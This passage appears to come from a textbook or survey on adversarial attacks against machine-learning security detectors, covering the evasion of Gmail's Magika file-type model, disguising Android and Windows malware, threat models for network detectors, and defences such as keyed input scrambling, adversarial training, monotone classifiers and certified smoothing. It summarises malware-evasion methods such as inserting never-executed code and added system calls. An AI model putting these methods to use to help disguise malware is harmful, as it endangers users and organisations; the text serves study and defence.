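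Rosenberg and colleagues write that attackers of cloud services try to limit their queries because they may have to pay for each one, and because many queries from one computer may arouse suspicion and lead the service to stop answering. A malware author who can run the detector offline has neither problem. A record of an attack should therefore state the number of queries and what each one returned. Šrndić and Laskov point out that PDFrate gave attackers more information than it had to by reporting a percentage instead of a decision.

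Some attackers also query the target to train the surrogate, which is a form of model extraction. Others train it entirely on data they have collected, as Šrndić and Laskov did, and contact the target only to deliver the finished file.

### Gmail's file-type model

Nasr and colleagues, then all at Google or Google DeepMind, studied Magika, the model that identifies file types in Gmail's chain of scanners. Magika was part of a production security system, but outsiders could get full knowledge of it. If an attacker can make it mistake a malicious PDF for another kind of file, Gmail may send the PDF to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs, and the attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

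Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail was using the same weights. The researchers guessed that the weights were the same, then tested the guess by sending samples through Gmail and comparing the results with the published model's. Magika's developers had never claimed it could resist attacks. Gmail had adopted it because it identified many important file types more accurately than older tools.

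The weights let the researchers calculate which of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads had the most influence on its answer. They tried other values for those bytes, kept the change that helped the attack most, and repeated this. Their test set contained 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When they ignored whether the altered files would still open, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them.

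They then allowed changes only where the file format tolerates them, and tested seven common file types, including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify the file in 90% of cases, and changing more bytes worked every time. They checked that the malicious functions still worked in the files used in their live demonstration, but did not check all formats exhaustively.

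Misleading Magika is only one step towards delivering malware. Gmail also uses file extensions and other type detectors to route attachments, so a file whose name ends in ".pdf" goes to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies it. For a live test, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, removed its extension and altered it to mislead both Magika and the older type detectors. Gmail delivered it to a second account of their own, and it opened normally on one version of Linux. On other systems, the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The test proves that this route through Gmail existed, but it involved only one file, so the 90% figure measures success against Magika, not Gmail.

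### A defence that depends on a secret

One defence is to stop using the published weights, and Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making Gmail's private model differ from the public one. They assumed an attacker who knows the design, the training code and the defence, and can collect similar data, but lacks the private weights and any secret settings. They call this attacker black-box, although under NIST's definitions someone who knows the model's design is a grey-box attacker.

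| What the defender keeps secret | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | attacks the model directly | 90% success with 5 bytes |
| weights from a new training run | trains one surrogate | 35% success with 10 bytes |
| weights from a new training run | trains many surrogates | success approaches that of a direct attack |
| weights and which bytes the model reads | trains up to 4,096 surrogates | success above 90% |
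| weights and a key that scrambles the input | trains 512 surrogates | 20% success with 50 bytes |

An attacker who trains many surrogates looks for changes that fool all of them, because these are less likely to exploit a quirk of one training run and more likely to work on the private model. Hiding which bytes the model reads made this harder, but the number of plausible choices is limited. An attacker can train surrogates for a large sample of them, or send probe files to Gmail to narrow them down. The researchers also tried training the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, but attackers could overcome that too by training more surrogates.

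The defence that Google adopted uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher. It splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key before the model processes it. The private model learns to recognise file types from files scrambled in this way. Changing one byte of the original also changes other bytes in the scrambled block, in a way that depends on the key. If an attacker's surrogate models use other keys, changes that work on them will therefore have unpredictable effects on Gmail's model.

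The cipher normally scrambles its input in several rounds. More rounds would hide the patterns more thoroughly from attackers, but also from the model, whose accuracy fell sharply with each extra round. One round was enough to disrupt transfer and added less than a microsecond per file.

As in cryptography, the attacker may know everything about the method except the key. There are far more possible keys than ways to choose which bytes to read, so the attacker can't feasibly train surrogates on a representative sample of keys. If the key and the weights leak, the attacker has white-box access again. Google would then have to choose a new key and train a new model, because the old model works only on files scrambled with the old key.

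Nasr and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Attackers with a large enough budget do better by querying the private model directly than by relying on transfer. Changing many bytes at random also causes some errors, and the researchers suspect that these errors, not transfer, explain part of the remaining 20%.

The fall from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 reflects both the key and the attacker's knowledge, since the 90% is for an attacker with the weights and the 20% is for one without them. A fairer comparison is between the private models in the table. Attackers with many surrogates did almost as well against a model that Google had only retrained as if they had its weights, but 512 surrogates achieved only 20% against the model with the key, even with 50 bytes.

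### Is it reasonable to assume a white-box attacker?

Rosenberg and colleagues write that white-box attacks require "an unreasonable amount of knowledge" in cybersecurity, and they mark this as a weakness when they rate published attacks. Their argument has three premises:

1. An attack is more important for security if real attackers could carry it out.
2. A white-box attack requires knowledge of the model's architecture, and often of its settings.
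3. People who attack security products rarely have this knowledge.

They conclude that white-box attacks are less valuable in security than in other fields. NIST defends white-box tests with an argument that needs two premises, the second of which it leaves unstated:

1. The purpose of the test is to find out how a system and its defences hold up against the worst possible attacker.
2. No attacker is worse than one who knows everything.

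These arguments conflict less than they seem to. NIST agrees that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and calls black-box attacks the most practical. One can accept all five premises and hold that a white-box attack is a good test of a defence, even though it is weak evidence of what criminals will do next month. The disagreement matters in practice when a detector fails a white-box test and the vendor has to decide whether to spend money fixing it.

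The third premise of Rosenberg and colleagues is the most open to challenge because, as they acknowledge, attackers can get the knowledge from insiders or by reverse engineering. The premise also matters less if attackers can succeed without that knowledge. Against PDFrate, attacks with full knowledge did only slightly better than attacks with partial knowledge of the features. Against Drebin, however, hiding features from the attacker cut the success rate of poisoning from about half to at most 12%. A vendor who looked only at the white-box result would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger from less informed attackers.

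NIST's second premise is true of attackers, since someone who knows everything can ignore whatever doesn't help, but it isn't always true of tests, because a test covers only the methods the researcher tries. A researcher who knows every detail of a set of decision trees but tries only gradient methods will find nothing, while someone who sees only the trees' decisions may find a disguise by trial and error. A white-box test is a worst-case test only if it also includes the methods open to less informed attackers.

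The Gmail study settles one part of the dispute by showing that the white-box assumption can be realistic for a production security system. Anyone could download the weights Gmail was using, without an insider or reverse engineering. The study does not show how common this is. Google chose to publish Magika, which identifies file types, but a vendor has more reason to hide a model that separates malware from benign files. The study also does not show that criminals used the weights, and Nasr and colleagues say there are very few known cases of attackers using gradients to do harm on a production system.

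The study also leaves open how a vendor should judge a defence like Gmail's, which a white-box attacker can still defeat. White-box tests would rule it out, even though it makes attacks much harder for everyone without the key. If the vendor accepted black-box tests instead, it would approve the defence but then have to estimate how likely the key is to leak, which depends more on Google's staff and computers than on the model.

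## What the attacker can change, and whether the result still works

When Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail's file-type model, they had to change more bytes once they limited themselves to changes that the file format tolerates. They knew the model's weights in both tests, so the restriction affected only what they could change.

Capability means what the attacker can read, add, alter or query, and how much. It determines which attacks are possible, while knowledge helps the attacker choose among them. A malware author who can add strings to a program has the capability to evade the toy detector, but may never try this without knowing that the detector counts strings.

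### Six capabilities and four levels of access

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. The table gives each one a security example.

| Capability | Security example |
|---|---|
| Training data control | a spammer sends messages that a filter will later train on |
| Label limit | a malware author uploads files but can't choose the labels that antivirus engines give them |
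| Model control | several companies train a shared intrusion detector by sending updates to a central server, and one of them sends a harmful update |
| Source code control | somebody alters a software library that a vendor uses for training |
| Testing data control | a phisher rewrites a web page before sending out the link |
| Query access | a malware author submits files to an online scanner and reads the verdicts |

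The label limit is really a restriction on training data control. The list also doesn't show how much control an attacker has. An attacker who can only add strings to a program and one who can also sign it both have testing data control, but the second has more ways to evade the toy detector.

Rosenberg and colleagues divide access to the training set into four levels:

- None. A malware author buys an antivirus product and tries disguises on it without ever seeing the vendor's files.
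- Read. An attacker downloads a public training set, such as one of those behind PDFrate, and trains a surrogate on it.
- Add. An attacker uploads harmless programs to a service from which vendors buy labelled files.
- Modify. A dishonest employee of the vendor changes the labels of files already in the training set.

How hard it is to gain access to a detector's training data depends on who trains the detector. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) compares detectors that a company builds itself with commercial ones. An intruder in the company's network might find the machine that stores an in-house detector's training data, but strict access rules or a separate network segment usually protect it. To reach a commercial detector's training data, the intruder would have to break into the vendor as well,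 which is less likely but could put all the vendor's customers at risk.

Apruzzese and colleagues also consider an intruder who generates traffic in the hope that the detector will retrain on it. They call this strategy unfeasible without read access, because the intruder can't check whether the traffic entered the training set. That seems too strong, since a spammer whose messages cost almost nothing can send more of them and accept the uncertainty. The objection is more convincing for the attacker who gradually raised the traffic monitor's threshold. If the monitor has ignored the extra traffic, the attacker's final transfer of 200 units will set off an alarm.

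### Whether reading is a capability or knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues count reading the training data as knowledge, and one reason to do so is that reading it doesn't change the detector. But in their discussion of capabilities, they add that access to data, code or parameters can be crucial even for an attacker who can't modify them.

It is clearest to treat permission to open the dataset as a capability and what the attacker learns from it as knowledge. The defender can withdraw the permission, but once the attacker has learned something, the defender can make that knowledge obsolete only by changing the detector.

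Read access doesn't always give an attacker useful knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a company that stores raw network packets and computes the detector's features from them just before training. An attacker who copies the packets still has to guess which features the detector uses. A record of an attack should therefore list read access under capability and what the attacker learned from it under knowledge.

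### Why changing the numbers is not changing the file

A detector's feature space is the set of number lists that its model can take as input. Its problem space is the set of real files, packets or emails from which the detector computes those numbers. A feature-vector attack changes only the numbers, while an end-to-end attack produces a working file, packet or email.

Converting a file to a list of feature values is easy, because the detector does it for every sample, but building a working malicious file from a chosen list is much harder. Many different files have the same features, and most of them are useless to the attacker. For example, the toy detector describes the malicious program with three benign strings as (1, 1, 3, 0), but it describes some harmless programs that way too. Other lists may not correspond to any working version of the malware. The attacker can easily change the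 privileges feature to 0 in a list, but can't remove administrator privileges from a program that needs them to do its damage.

An attacker who knows how a file's features should change must still work out which changes to the file would produce that result. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It is less serious for images, because an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels and change those. Counting strings or checking a signature has no gradient, so the attacker can't trace a desired change in the features back to particular bytes.

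Rosenberg and colleagues point out that changing an arbitrary byte in a program can produce an invalid instruction and crash it. What a program does may also depend on its input, so a single successful run in a laboratory doesn't show that the altered version will work with whatever it encounters on a victim's machine.

The same problem arises with network traffic. Many intrusion detectors examine flows, which summarise a conversation between two machines using features such as its duration and the number of bytes exchanged. A researcher can increase a flow's duration by editing a number, but a real attacker has to make the malware communicate more slowly. The features also constrain each other. A packet can hold at most about 64 kilobytes, so a flow of ten packets can't contain a million bytes. Apruzzese and colleagues note that an attacker could edit the features directly only by controlling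 the component that computes them. An attacker with that much control has simpler ways to defeat the detector.

Some attacks on behavioural detectors edit the log of a program's actions. Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, object that the attacker would need high system privileges to change the log before the detector reads it, and that the log might be encrypted. They instead add harmless actions to the malware's source code. These actions have to come in an order that works, because a program that tries to read a file after closing it will get an error. They assume that the attacker has the source code, which is reasonable for the malware's author but less so for a criminal who bought the finished program.

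### A definition of attacks on real objects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned these requirements into a general definition. Let z be the original file, T a sequence of changes to it, and φ the feature extraction. The attacker's problem is then

choose T to make f(φ(T(z))) as small as possible, such that
T uses only available transformations,
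t(T(z)) = t(z) for every behaviour test t,
T(z) passes every plausibility check, and
c(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step c

where f falls below 0 when the detector makes the mistake the attacker wants. For evasion of the toy detector, f is the score. The four conditions work as follows:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. Someone altering a finished program may be able to add code but not safely remove any.
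- Preserved behaviour means that the altered file still does what the attacker needs. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a chosen set of tests.
- Plausibility means that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is often hard to check automatically.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive any cleaning that happens before the model sees the file, such as the removal of code that can never run.

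The last condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because it requires the cleaning to leave the altered file unchanged. If a malware author adds four benign strings and the vendor's software removes one, the file has changed, but the other three still get it past the toy detector.

To meet the conditions, the attacker may have to change features they would have preferred to leave alone. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the original list of features, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, then

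φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose a malware author adds one benign string to a signed malicious program that scores 0.5, aiming to lower the score to −0.4. A digital signature normally covers the file's contents, so adding the string invalidates the signature. δ is (0, 0, 1, 0), η is (0, 0, 0, −1), and the score rises to 1.6 instead. Adding the string before signing the file would avoid this side effect. In real software, side effects are harder to predict. For example, inserting a request to the operating system also means inserting valid parameters and the code that prepares them, which may make the program look more or less malicious.

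Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real files impose. This helps defenders because searching through features takes much less work than building files, and they can stop if no harmful combination exists. But the search has to include every feature change possible in a real file. For example, a search that allows only two added strings will find no way past the toy detector, even though a signed program with one string passes.

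A successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker also knows how to produce any permitted combination of features in a file that meets the four conditions. People who attack image classifiers come close to having this ability because they can set each pixel separately, but malware authors rarely do.

### Adding strings and adding a signature

Adding three strings and adding a valid signature each change a single number in the toy detector's feature space. The conditions show how much the two changes differ in practice.

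| | Three benign strings | A valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the malicious program | −0.2, pass | 0.5, flag |
| Availability | anyone who can edit the file | someone who can use a trusted signing key |
| Behaviour | usually unchanged if the program never uses the strings | unchanged |
| Plausibility | the strings may seem out of place to an analyst | the publisher's name may not fit the program |
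| Preprocessing | the vendor may ignore unused strings | the vendor may stop trusting the key |
| Side effects | invalidate any existing signature | none on the other three features |

A malware author can easily add strings to a file, but a vendor can easily discount them. If the vendor ignored text that a program never uses, the score would return to 2.5. The author could then make the program use the strings, perhaps by displaying them in a menu, but would have to check that the program still worked. Adding a signature wouldn't require this check, but most malware authors can't simply write one into a file.

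### Disguising Android malware with code from real apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on Drebin, the linear Android malware detector that Suciu and colleagues had earlier poisoned, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. The attacker had complete knowledge of both detectors.

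The method takes pieces of code with benign features from real apps and inserts them into malware. It preserves the malware's behaviour by placing each piece behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, but that is very hard for a program analysing the code to recognise as false. The inserted code never executes, but a detector that reads the file without running it still counts its features. The attack first estimates the side effects of each piece, then adds the most helpful pieces until the detector should classify the app as benign.

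The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Drebin detected 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, and the researchers tried to disguise only those. They report a 100% success rate because every app they managed to build got past the detector. But the tool that inserted the code sometimes failed, completing 89.5% of the apps aimed at Drebin and 80.4% of those aimed at Sec-SVM. These figures fell to 85% and 73.3% when the researchers wanted the apps to score well inside the benign range, and not just below the threshold. If failed builds are counted, the attack succeeded in between 73% and 90% of attempts. Bugs in the research prototype caused the failures, so a better tool might avoid many of them.

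Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, though they couldn't test every function. They also compared statistics such as app size with those of benign apps and found most within the normal range. For plausibility, they relied mainly on using code from real apps, and they did not report asking analysts to inspect the results.

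The experiment is strong evidence that attackers can turn feature changes into large numbers of installable apps. The evidence applies only to detectors that don't run the app, because code that never executes doesn't appear in a record of the app's behaviour.

### When the same malware behaves differently each time

Added actions can mislead a behavioural detector only if the program performs them. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on detectors that read the sequence of requests a Windows program makes to the operating system. The attack only adds requests, because removing or replacing existing ones could break the malware.

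A program may make different requests each time it runs, depending on the network, other programs and how the operating system divides its time, so an addition that disguises one recorded run may fail in the next. To deal with this, Digregorio and colleagues ran each sample five times and tried two methods, designing additions for the longest recorded run and looking for additions that work on all the recorded runs at once. They then modified the program itself, ran it another five times and counted the runs that the detector classified as benign.

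The first tests used recorded sequences alone. On the main dataset, the attack needed 27 added requests on average, compared with 202 for an earlier attack from 2018. When added requests could lengthen a sequence by at most 20%, the attack succeeded on 97% of sequences and the earlier one on 65%. The table compares these results with those for modified programs.

| What the researchers tested | Limit on added requests | Success |
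|---|---|---|
| Recorded sequences | 20% | 97% of sequences |
| Programs, using the longest run | 20% | 57% of runs |
| Programs, using all runs | 20% | 75% of runs |
| Programs, using the longest run | 120% | 57% of runs |
| Programs, using all runs | 120% | 65% of runs |
| Programs, best combination of settings | 5% | 99% of runs |

The 99% in the study's abstract is the best result for modified programs. It comes from 72 of 73 runs, covering about 15 programs in which the attack could use only a handful of different requests. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that such programs vary less from run to run. The fall from 97% to 57% or 75% at the same limit better indicates how much less effective the attack becomes when it moves from sequences to programs. The comparison is still rough, because the samples differ and a modified program can only make requests to which it already has access.

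The modified programs also had to keep working. The researchers took the requests that appeared in every run of the original and checked whether they all appeared somewhere in the runs of the modified version. This was true in 89% of cases, which they consider a lower bound because some of the differences may be natural variation. But the test could also overstate how many programs still worked, because it ignores anything the original did in only some of its runs and accepts a modified program that performs the required actions in different runs but never all together. The study reports this figure separately from the 99% evasion rate, so we can't conclude that 99% of programs both evaded detection and worked.

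Digregorio and colleagues also tested programs designed to fool one detector on a second detector. The attacker knew only that the second detector used sequences of requests. Between 47% and 63% of runs passed. At its recommended false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second detector could not reliably recognise even the original malware, so the researchers lowered its threshold until it flagged between 10% and 32.5% of benign programs. At 10%, the company that encounters 100,000 new files a day would get about 10,000 false alarms. Lowering the threshold didn't make evasion easier, because a program that passes at a low threshold would also pass at a higher one. The result suggests that the attack can transfer, but it can't show how well the attack would work against a detector that performs well with few false alarms.

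### Which attacks on network detectors are realistic

Intruders who want to hide from a network detector usually know less about it and can change less of it than the attackers in these experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the intruder already controls at least one device in the network, and they describe the intruder's power over five elements of the detector. "Power" includes both knowledge and capability, so it measures how much the intruder has to obtain before starting.

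| Element | Most realistic case | Harder to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | no access | access to the machines of the company or vendor |
| Features | partial knowledge, from general expertise | the full list |
| Model | no knowledge | its settings and parameters |
| Feedback | none | the detector's response to chosen traffic |
| Changes | to real traffic | to the features themselves |

Many malware authors can scan a file and see the verdict, but network intruders normally get no such feedback because the detector sends its alerts to the security staff. An intruder may learn something if the product blocks traffic automatically, or may buy the same product and test it elsewhere. Testing it elsewhere requires finding out which product the company uses, paying for it and imitating the company's network and settings. Apruzzese and colleagues expect this only from skilled and highly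 motivated attackers.

This ranking is based on how organisations usually deploy detectors, not on records of actual intrusions, and it doesn't apply to every security tool. For instance, Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker knows the model, but anyone could download the weights of Gmail's file-type model. Their assumption is more plausible for a network detector on a well-protected machine.

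Few published attacks fit the realistic column. In the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, only three of about two dozen entries dated 2019 or earlier alter the traffic itself, and the rest alter features. Rosenberg and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the attacks they reviewed on network and industrial detectors were end-to-end. Both surveys date from early 2021. Some later studies work with real packets, such as *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), but individual examples aren't enough to tell whether the proportion has risen.

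Feature-vector attacks can show which features a detector relies on too heavily. But a high success rate in such a study doesn't show that an intruder could produce traffic with the altered feature values, and a defender who trains on those values may be preparing for traffic that cannot exist.

### Why the smallest change is not the easiest one

Many studies measure an attack's difficulty by the size of the change it makes. This makes some sense for images, because every pixel is equally easy to alter and a smaller change is harder to see. In security, this measure can rank attacks incorrectly by difficulty.

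The attacker could disguise the malicious program by adding three strings, or by adding a signature and one string, which gives a score of −0.4. If distance is the total amount by which the features change, the first disguise has a distance of 3 and the second a distance of 2. If it is the number of features that change, the distances are 1 and 2. The two measures disagree about which disguise is smaller, and neither takes into account that the attacker can type the strings but may have to steal a signing key.

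In the Android experiment, Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, which by the usual measure makes it more robust. But a single piece of inserted code changes many features at once. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM were similar in size and related statistics to those that evaded Drebin, and the attack still worked on every app the tool completed. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting feature changes overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM gives.

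Apruzzese and colleagues require an altered sample to differ only slightly from the original. They reason that somebody could always evade a detector by writing completely new malware, so allowing larger changes would defeat the purpose of studying adversarial attacks. This limit is a sensible way to define a research topic, but a criminal has no reason to respect it if writing new malware is easier.

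The number of changes can still be informative when they are all of one kind. A program that makes 202 extra requests is more conspicuous than one that makes 27, and it has more chances to fail. Counting different kinds of change as equal is misleading.

A better measure would give each change to the file a cost and then look for the cheapest disguise that works. Suppose that adding a string costs 1 unit of effort, signing a file costs 1, and obtaining a signing key costs 1,000. Disguising n programs then costs

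strings only: 3n
signature and one string: 1,000 + 2n

For a single program, the signature costs 1,002 and the alternative costs 3. The author pays for the key once and can reuse it, so the signature becomes cheaper only after 1,000 programs.

If the vendor starts to ignore unused strings, the author must work each string into the program's code, which costs perhaps 5 units more. For n programs, the total is then 15n with strings and 1,000 + 6n with signatures, so signatures are cheaper for 112 programs or more. The vendor's change makes the attack more expensive, but it also gives large-scale attackers a reason to switch methods. If the vendor then stops trusting each key after 50 programs, the key alone costs 20 units per program, and strings are cheaper again.

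These prices are invented. Real ones would be hard to estimate, and would have to include the work of developing a method as well as the cost of each use. Pierazzi and colleagues measured the time taken to insert the code into an app, but not the time taken to build the tool. If 89% of altered programs work and the attacker can test them and start again, failures raise the average cost per working program by about 12%. Changes also can't always be priced separately, because putting a string into a signed file means paying to sign it again.

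The cost also depends on the attacker. A criminal who already has a stolen key would pay nothing more, while someone who bought finished malware without its source code might be unable to add strings to it, however much they spent. A vendor would therefore need a separate estimate for each kind of attacker it expects, and some idea of what each stands to gain.

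## Defences against evasion of a deployed detector

A vendor can look for a defence that suits the attackers it expects. Rosenberg and colleagues divide defences into detection methods, which try to recognise samples that an attacker has altered, and robustness methods, which try to make the detector classify such samples correctly without identifying them as altered. They also call a defence attack-specific if building it requires examples produced by the attack, and attack-agnostic if it doesn't.

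The two divisions are independent. Adding disguised malware to the training set is an attack-specific robustness method. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an attack-agnostic detection method from Kravchik and Shabtai, which looked for false readings in data from industrial plants. To evade it, attackers had to give up much of the damage they could have done, so a defence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent evasion altogether.

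Rosenberg and colleagues prefer attack-agnostic defences, but they overstate what these can do when they describe them as working against all types of attack. Sequence squeezing, which they give as an example, protects behavioural detectors by merging similar actions into a single feature, and it needs no samples of attacks. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, point out that it helps when malware replaces a well-known malicious action with a less familiar equivalent, but not when malware inserts harmless actions.

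The defences in this section all address attackers who want the detector to miss a threat, but they assume different knowledge and capabilities. Gmail's scrambling of file bytes assumes that the attacker lacks a secret key. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the detector but knows little about its design, and who can insert or replace actions but not simply remove them. Their detector learns which short groups of actions help to distinguish malicious from normal programs, and discards everything else. Opening, reading and closing a file could form one such group. An attacker who knew the groups could insert a complete harmless one, which the detector would keep. The detector also analyses how the groups relate to each other, which might expose the insertion, but tests against an attacker who doesn't know the groups can't show whether it would.

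### Training on disguised malware

Adversarial training teaches a detector to classify altered samples correctly. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard version as a min-max problem:

choose θ to make this as small as possible:
average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

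This is the worst-case loss by which Carlini and colleagues measure robustness, except that the defender now chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise it. Inside the brackets, the attacker chooses the change δ that maximises the loss, from the set S of changes it can make to a sample. In practice, the training program finds a harmful change to each sample, adjusts the parameters so that the model handles the altered sample better, and repeats this with the adjusted model. For a neural network, this takes about 8 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training. Adversarial retraining, a version that takes less computing, generates the altered samples once and adds them to the original data.

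For the toy detector, suppose S allows up to three added strings. Each string lowers the score, so the worst version of the malicious program always has three. Training on this version could shrink the weight on benign strings from −0.9 to −0.8, which would raise the program's score from −0.2 to 0.1 and get it flagged. But harmless programs with the same four features would also score 0.1 and get flagged. An attacker with a signature would still evade the detector by adding one string, with a score of −0.3, because S did not include signatures.

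S therefore defines the attacker's assumed capability. The formula assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge, because it uses the worst change in S however much the attacker knows. In practice, training only approximates that worst change, so an attacker who searches harder may find a worse one that training missed.

### Training on changes that no real file could contain

Realistic training examples are slow to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are much faster to generate, protects a detector against realistic attacks. In their experiments, an attack that altered real Windows programs and checked that they still ran took 45 seconds per example, while one that changed only the feature values took 0.002 seconds. The table shows the share of realistic attack samples that each model still classified correctly.

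| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris dataset | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76% | 75–77% | 95% |

Unrealistic examples gave complete protection for traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), partial protection for tweets and almost none for malware. Using 6,000 unrealistic malware examples instead of 1,500 didn't help.

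Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the attacks changed the features. On botnet traffic, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port, and moved the samples in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.88 on the Neris data. On malware, the average was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved the samples much further.

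Part of the malware result may have another explanation. Because the detector was a set of decision trees, one group of unrealistic examples came from the gradient of a separate neural network, and those examples may not have fooled the trees. However, examples from a search method that needs no gradient didn't help either.

The 100% botnet result is less impressive than it looks. The "realistic" attack produced feature values that obey the rules of network traffic, but it did not produce the traffic itself. The measure also counts only malicious samples, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The trained detector still ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic 97% of the time on the Neris data, but only 64% of the time on another dataset, Rbot, so its perfect score on Rbot is little evidence that it is usable.

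### Detectors that added content can't fool

A detector is monotone if increasing a feature never lowers its score. The toy detector becomes monotone if the vendor removes its two negative weights, leaving

score = 2.0 × privileges + 1.5 × packed − 1.0

| File | Original detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious program with three benign strings | −0.2, pass | 2.5, flag |
| Harmless installer, signed | −1.0, pass | 1.0, flag |
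| Harmless program, signed and packed, with elevated privileges and two benign strings | −1.3, pass | 2.5, flag |

Added strings no longer help the malware author, even one who knows every weight, but the detector now also ignores evidence that a file is benign. Raising the threshold to 1.2 would let the installer pass again, but no threshold can separate the harmless packed program from the malware, because both score 2.5. At a threshold of 1.2, the malware author could also evade detection by unpacking the malware, which lowers its score to 1.0.

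The guarantee therefore holds however much the attacker knows, as long as they can only add features. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that an attacker can then fool such a model only by removing the features it associates with malware. Monotonicity also does not protect a company whose rival wants its software blocked, because adding suspicious features can still raise the software's score.

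Researchers have long tried to reduce the misclassification of benign files. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a network that has no negative weights, then relaxes the restriction to regain accuracy. This weakens the guarantee, because an attacker may be able to add features that lower the score.

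*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) suggests choosing features according to what attackers can do to them. A vendor can use any classifier on features that are hard to change, or a monotone classifier on features that attackers can only increase. In the toy case, the vendor might decide that malware authors can strip a signature from a file but can't obtain a valid one. It could then replace the signature feature with its opposite, "unsigned":

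score = 2.0 × privileges + 1.5 × packed + 2.0 × unsigned − 3.0

No weight is negative, so this detector is monotone too. The unsigned malware scores 2.5 and the signed harmless program 0.5, and a threshold of 1.2 separates them. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption about signatures, since malware signed with a stolen key would also score 0.5.

The paper also proves that every robust classifier can be expressed as a monotone one if the vendor processes the features suitably. Monotonicity therefore need not rule out good performance, but the vendor still has to find suitable features. The proof gives little help with this, because the processing could consist of running the robust classifier and using its decision as the only feature.

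*More Is Never Less* (2026) presents MalSets, a detector that converts each feature of a file into a list of numbers and combines the lists by keeping the largest number in each position. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but can't lower them. The conversion can be any learned function, but the last part of the model, which turns the maxima into a score, must be monotone so that adding a feature can't lower the score either. In a detector that adds the lists together instead, many benign features can outweigh a few malicious ones.

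The paper reports that MalSets matches the robustness of earlier monotone detectors without their loss of performance on unmodified files. However, it can't avoid the basic conflict between the two. If a benign file contains every feature of some malicious file plus others, any detector that is monotone under additions must score the benign file at least as high as the malicious one. The reported performance therefore implies that such pairs are rare in the test data, which is plausible for files with many distinctive features.

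### A guarantee for a limited number of bytes

Some defences come with a certificate, a guarantee that the decision on a particular file will stay the same under any change within a stated limit. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) provides one for detectors that read raw bytes. It makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each copy at random, runs a detector on what remains, and takes the majority decision. Huang and colleagues trained this detector on files shortened in the same way, because conventionally trained detectors generally perform poorly on such files.

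Suppose RS-Del deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, and an attacker replaces 128 bytes. The probability that a copy contains none of the attacker's bytes is 0.995^128, or about 53%. Such copies are the same as copies of the original file from which RS-Del happened to delete those 128 positions. If the underlying detector would flag every copy of the original, it must also flag at least 53% of the copies of the altered file, so the majority still says "malicious". In general, the share of flagged copies can't fall below

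μ − 1 + p^r

where μ is the share for the original file, p is the deletion probability and r is the number of bytes the attacker changes. The certificate holds as long as this value is at least one half. With p at 99.5%, it covers 138 changes if μ is 1, and 101 if μ is 0.9.

The certificate covers any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the limit. It holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the source of its random numbers, and has unlimited computing power. RS-Del estimates μ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability. A file can also be certified when the original decision was wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that RS-Del both classifies correctly and certifies. On one dataset, this was 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes.

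At that setting, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Accuracy fell further on a second dataset, collected from VirusTotal, where a deletion probability of 99% reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9% and the median certificate covered only 68 bytes. Certifying one file takes on the order of 1,000 runs of the underlying detector.

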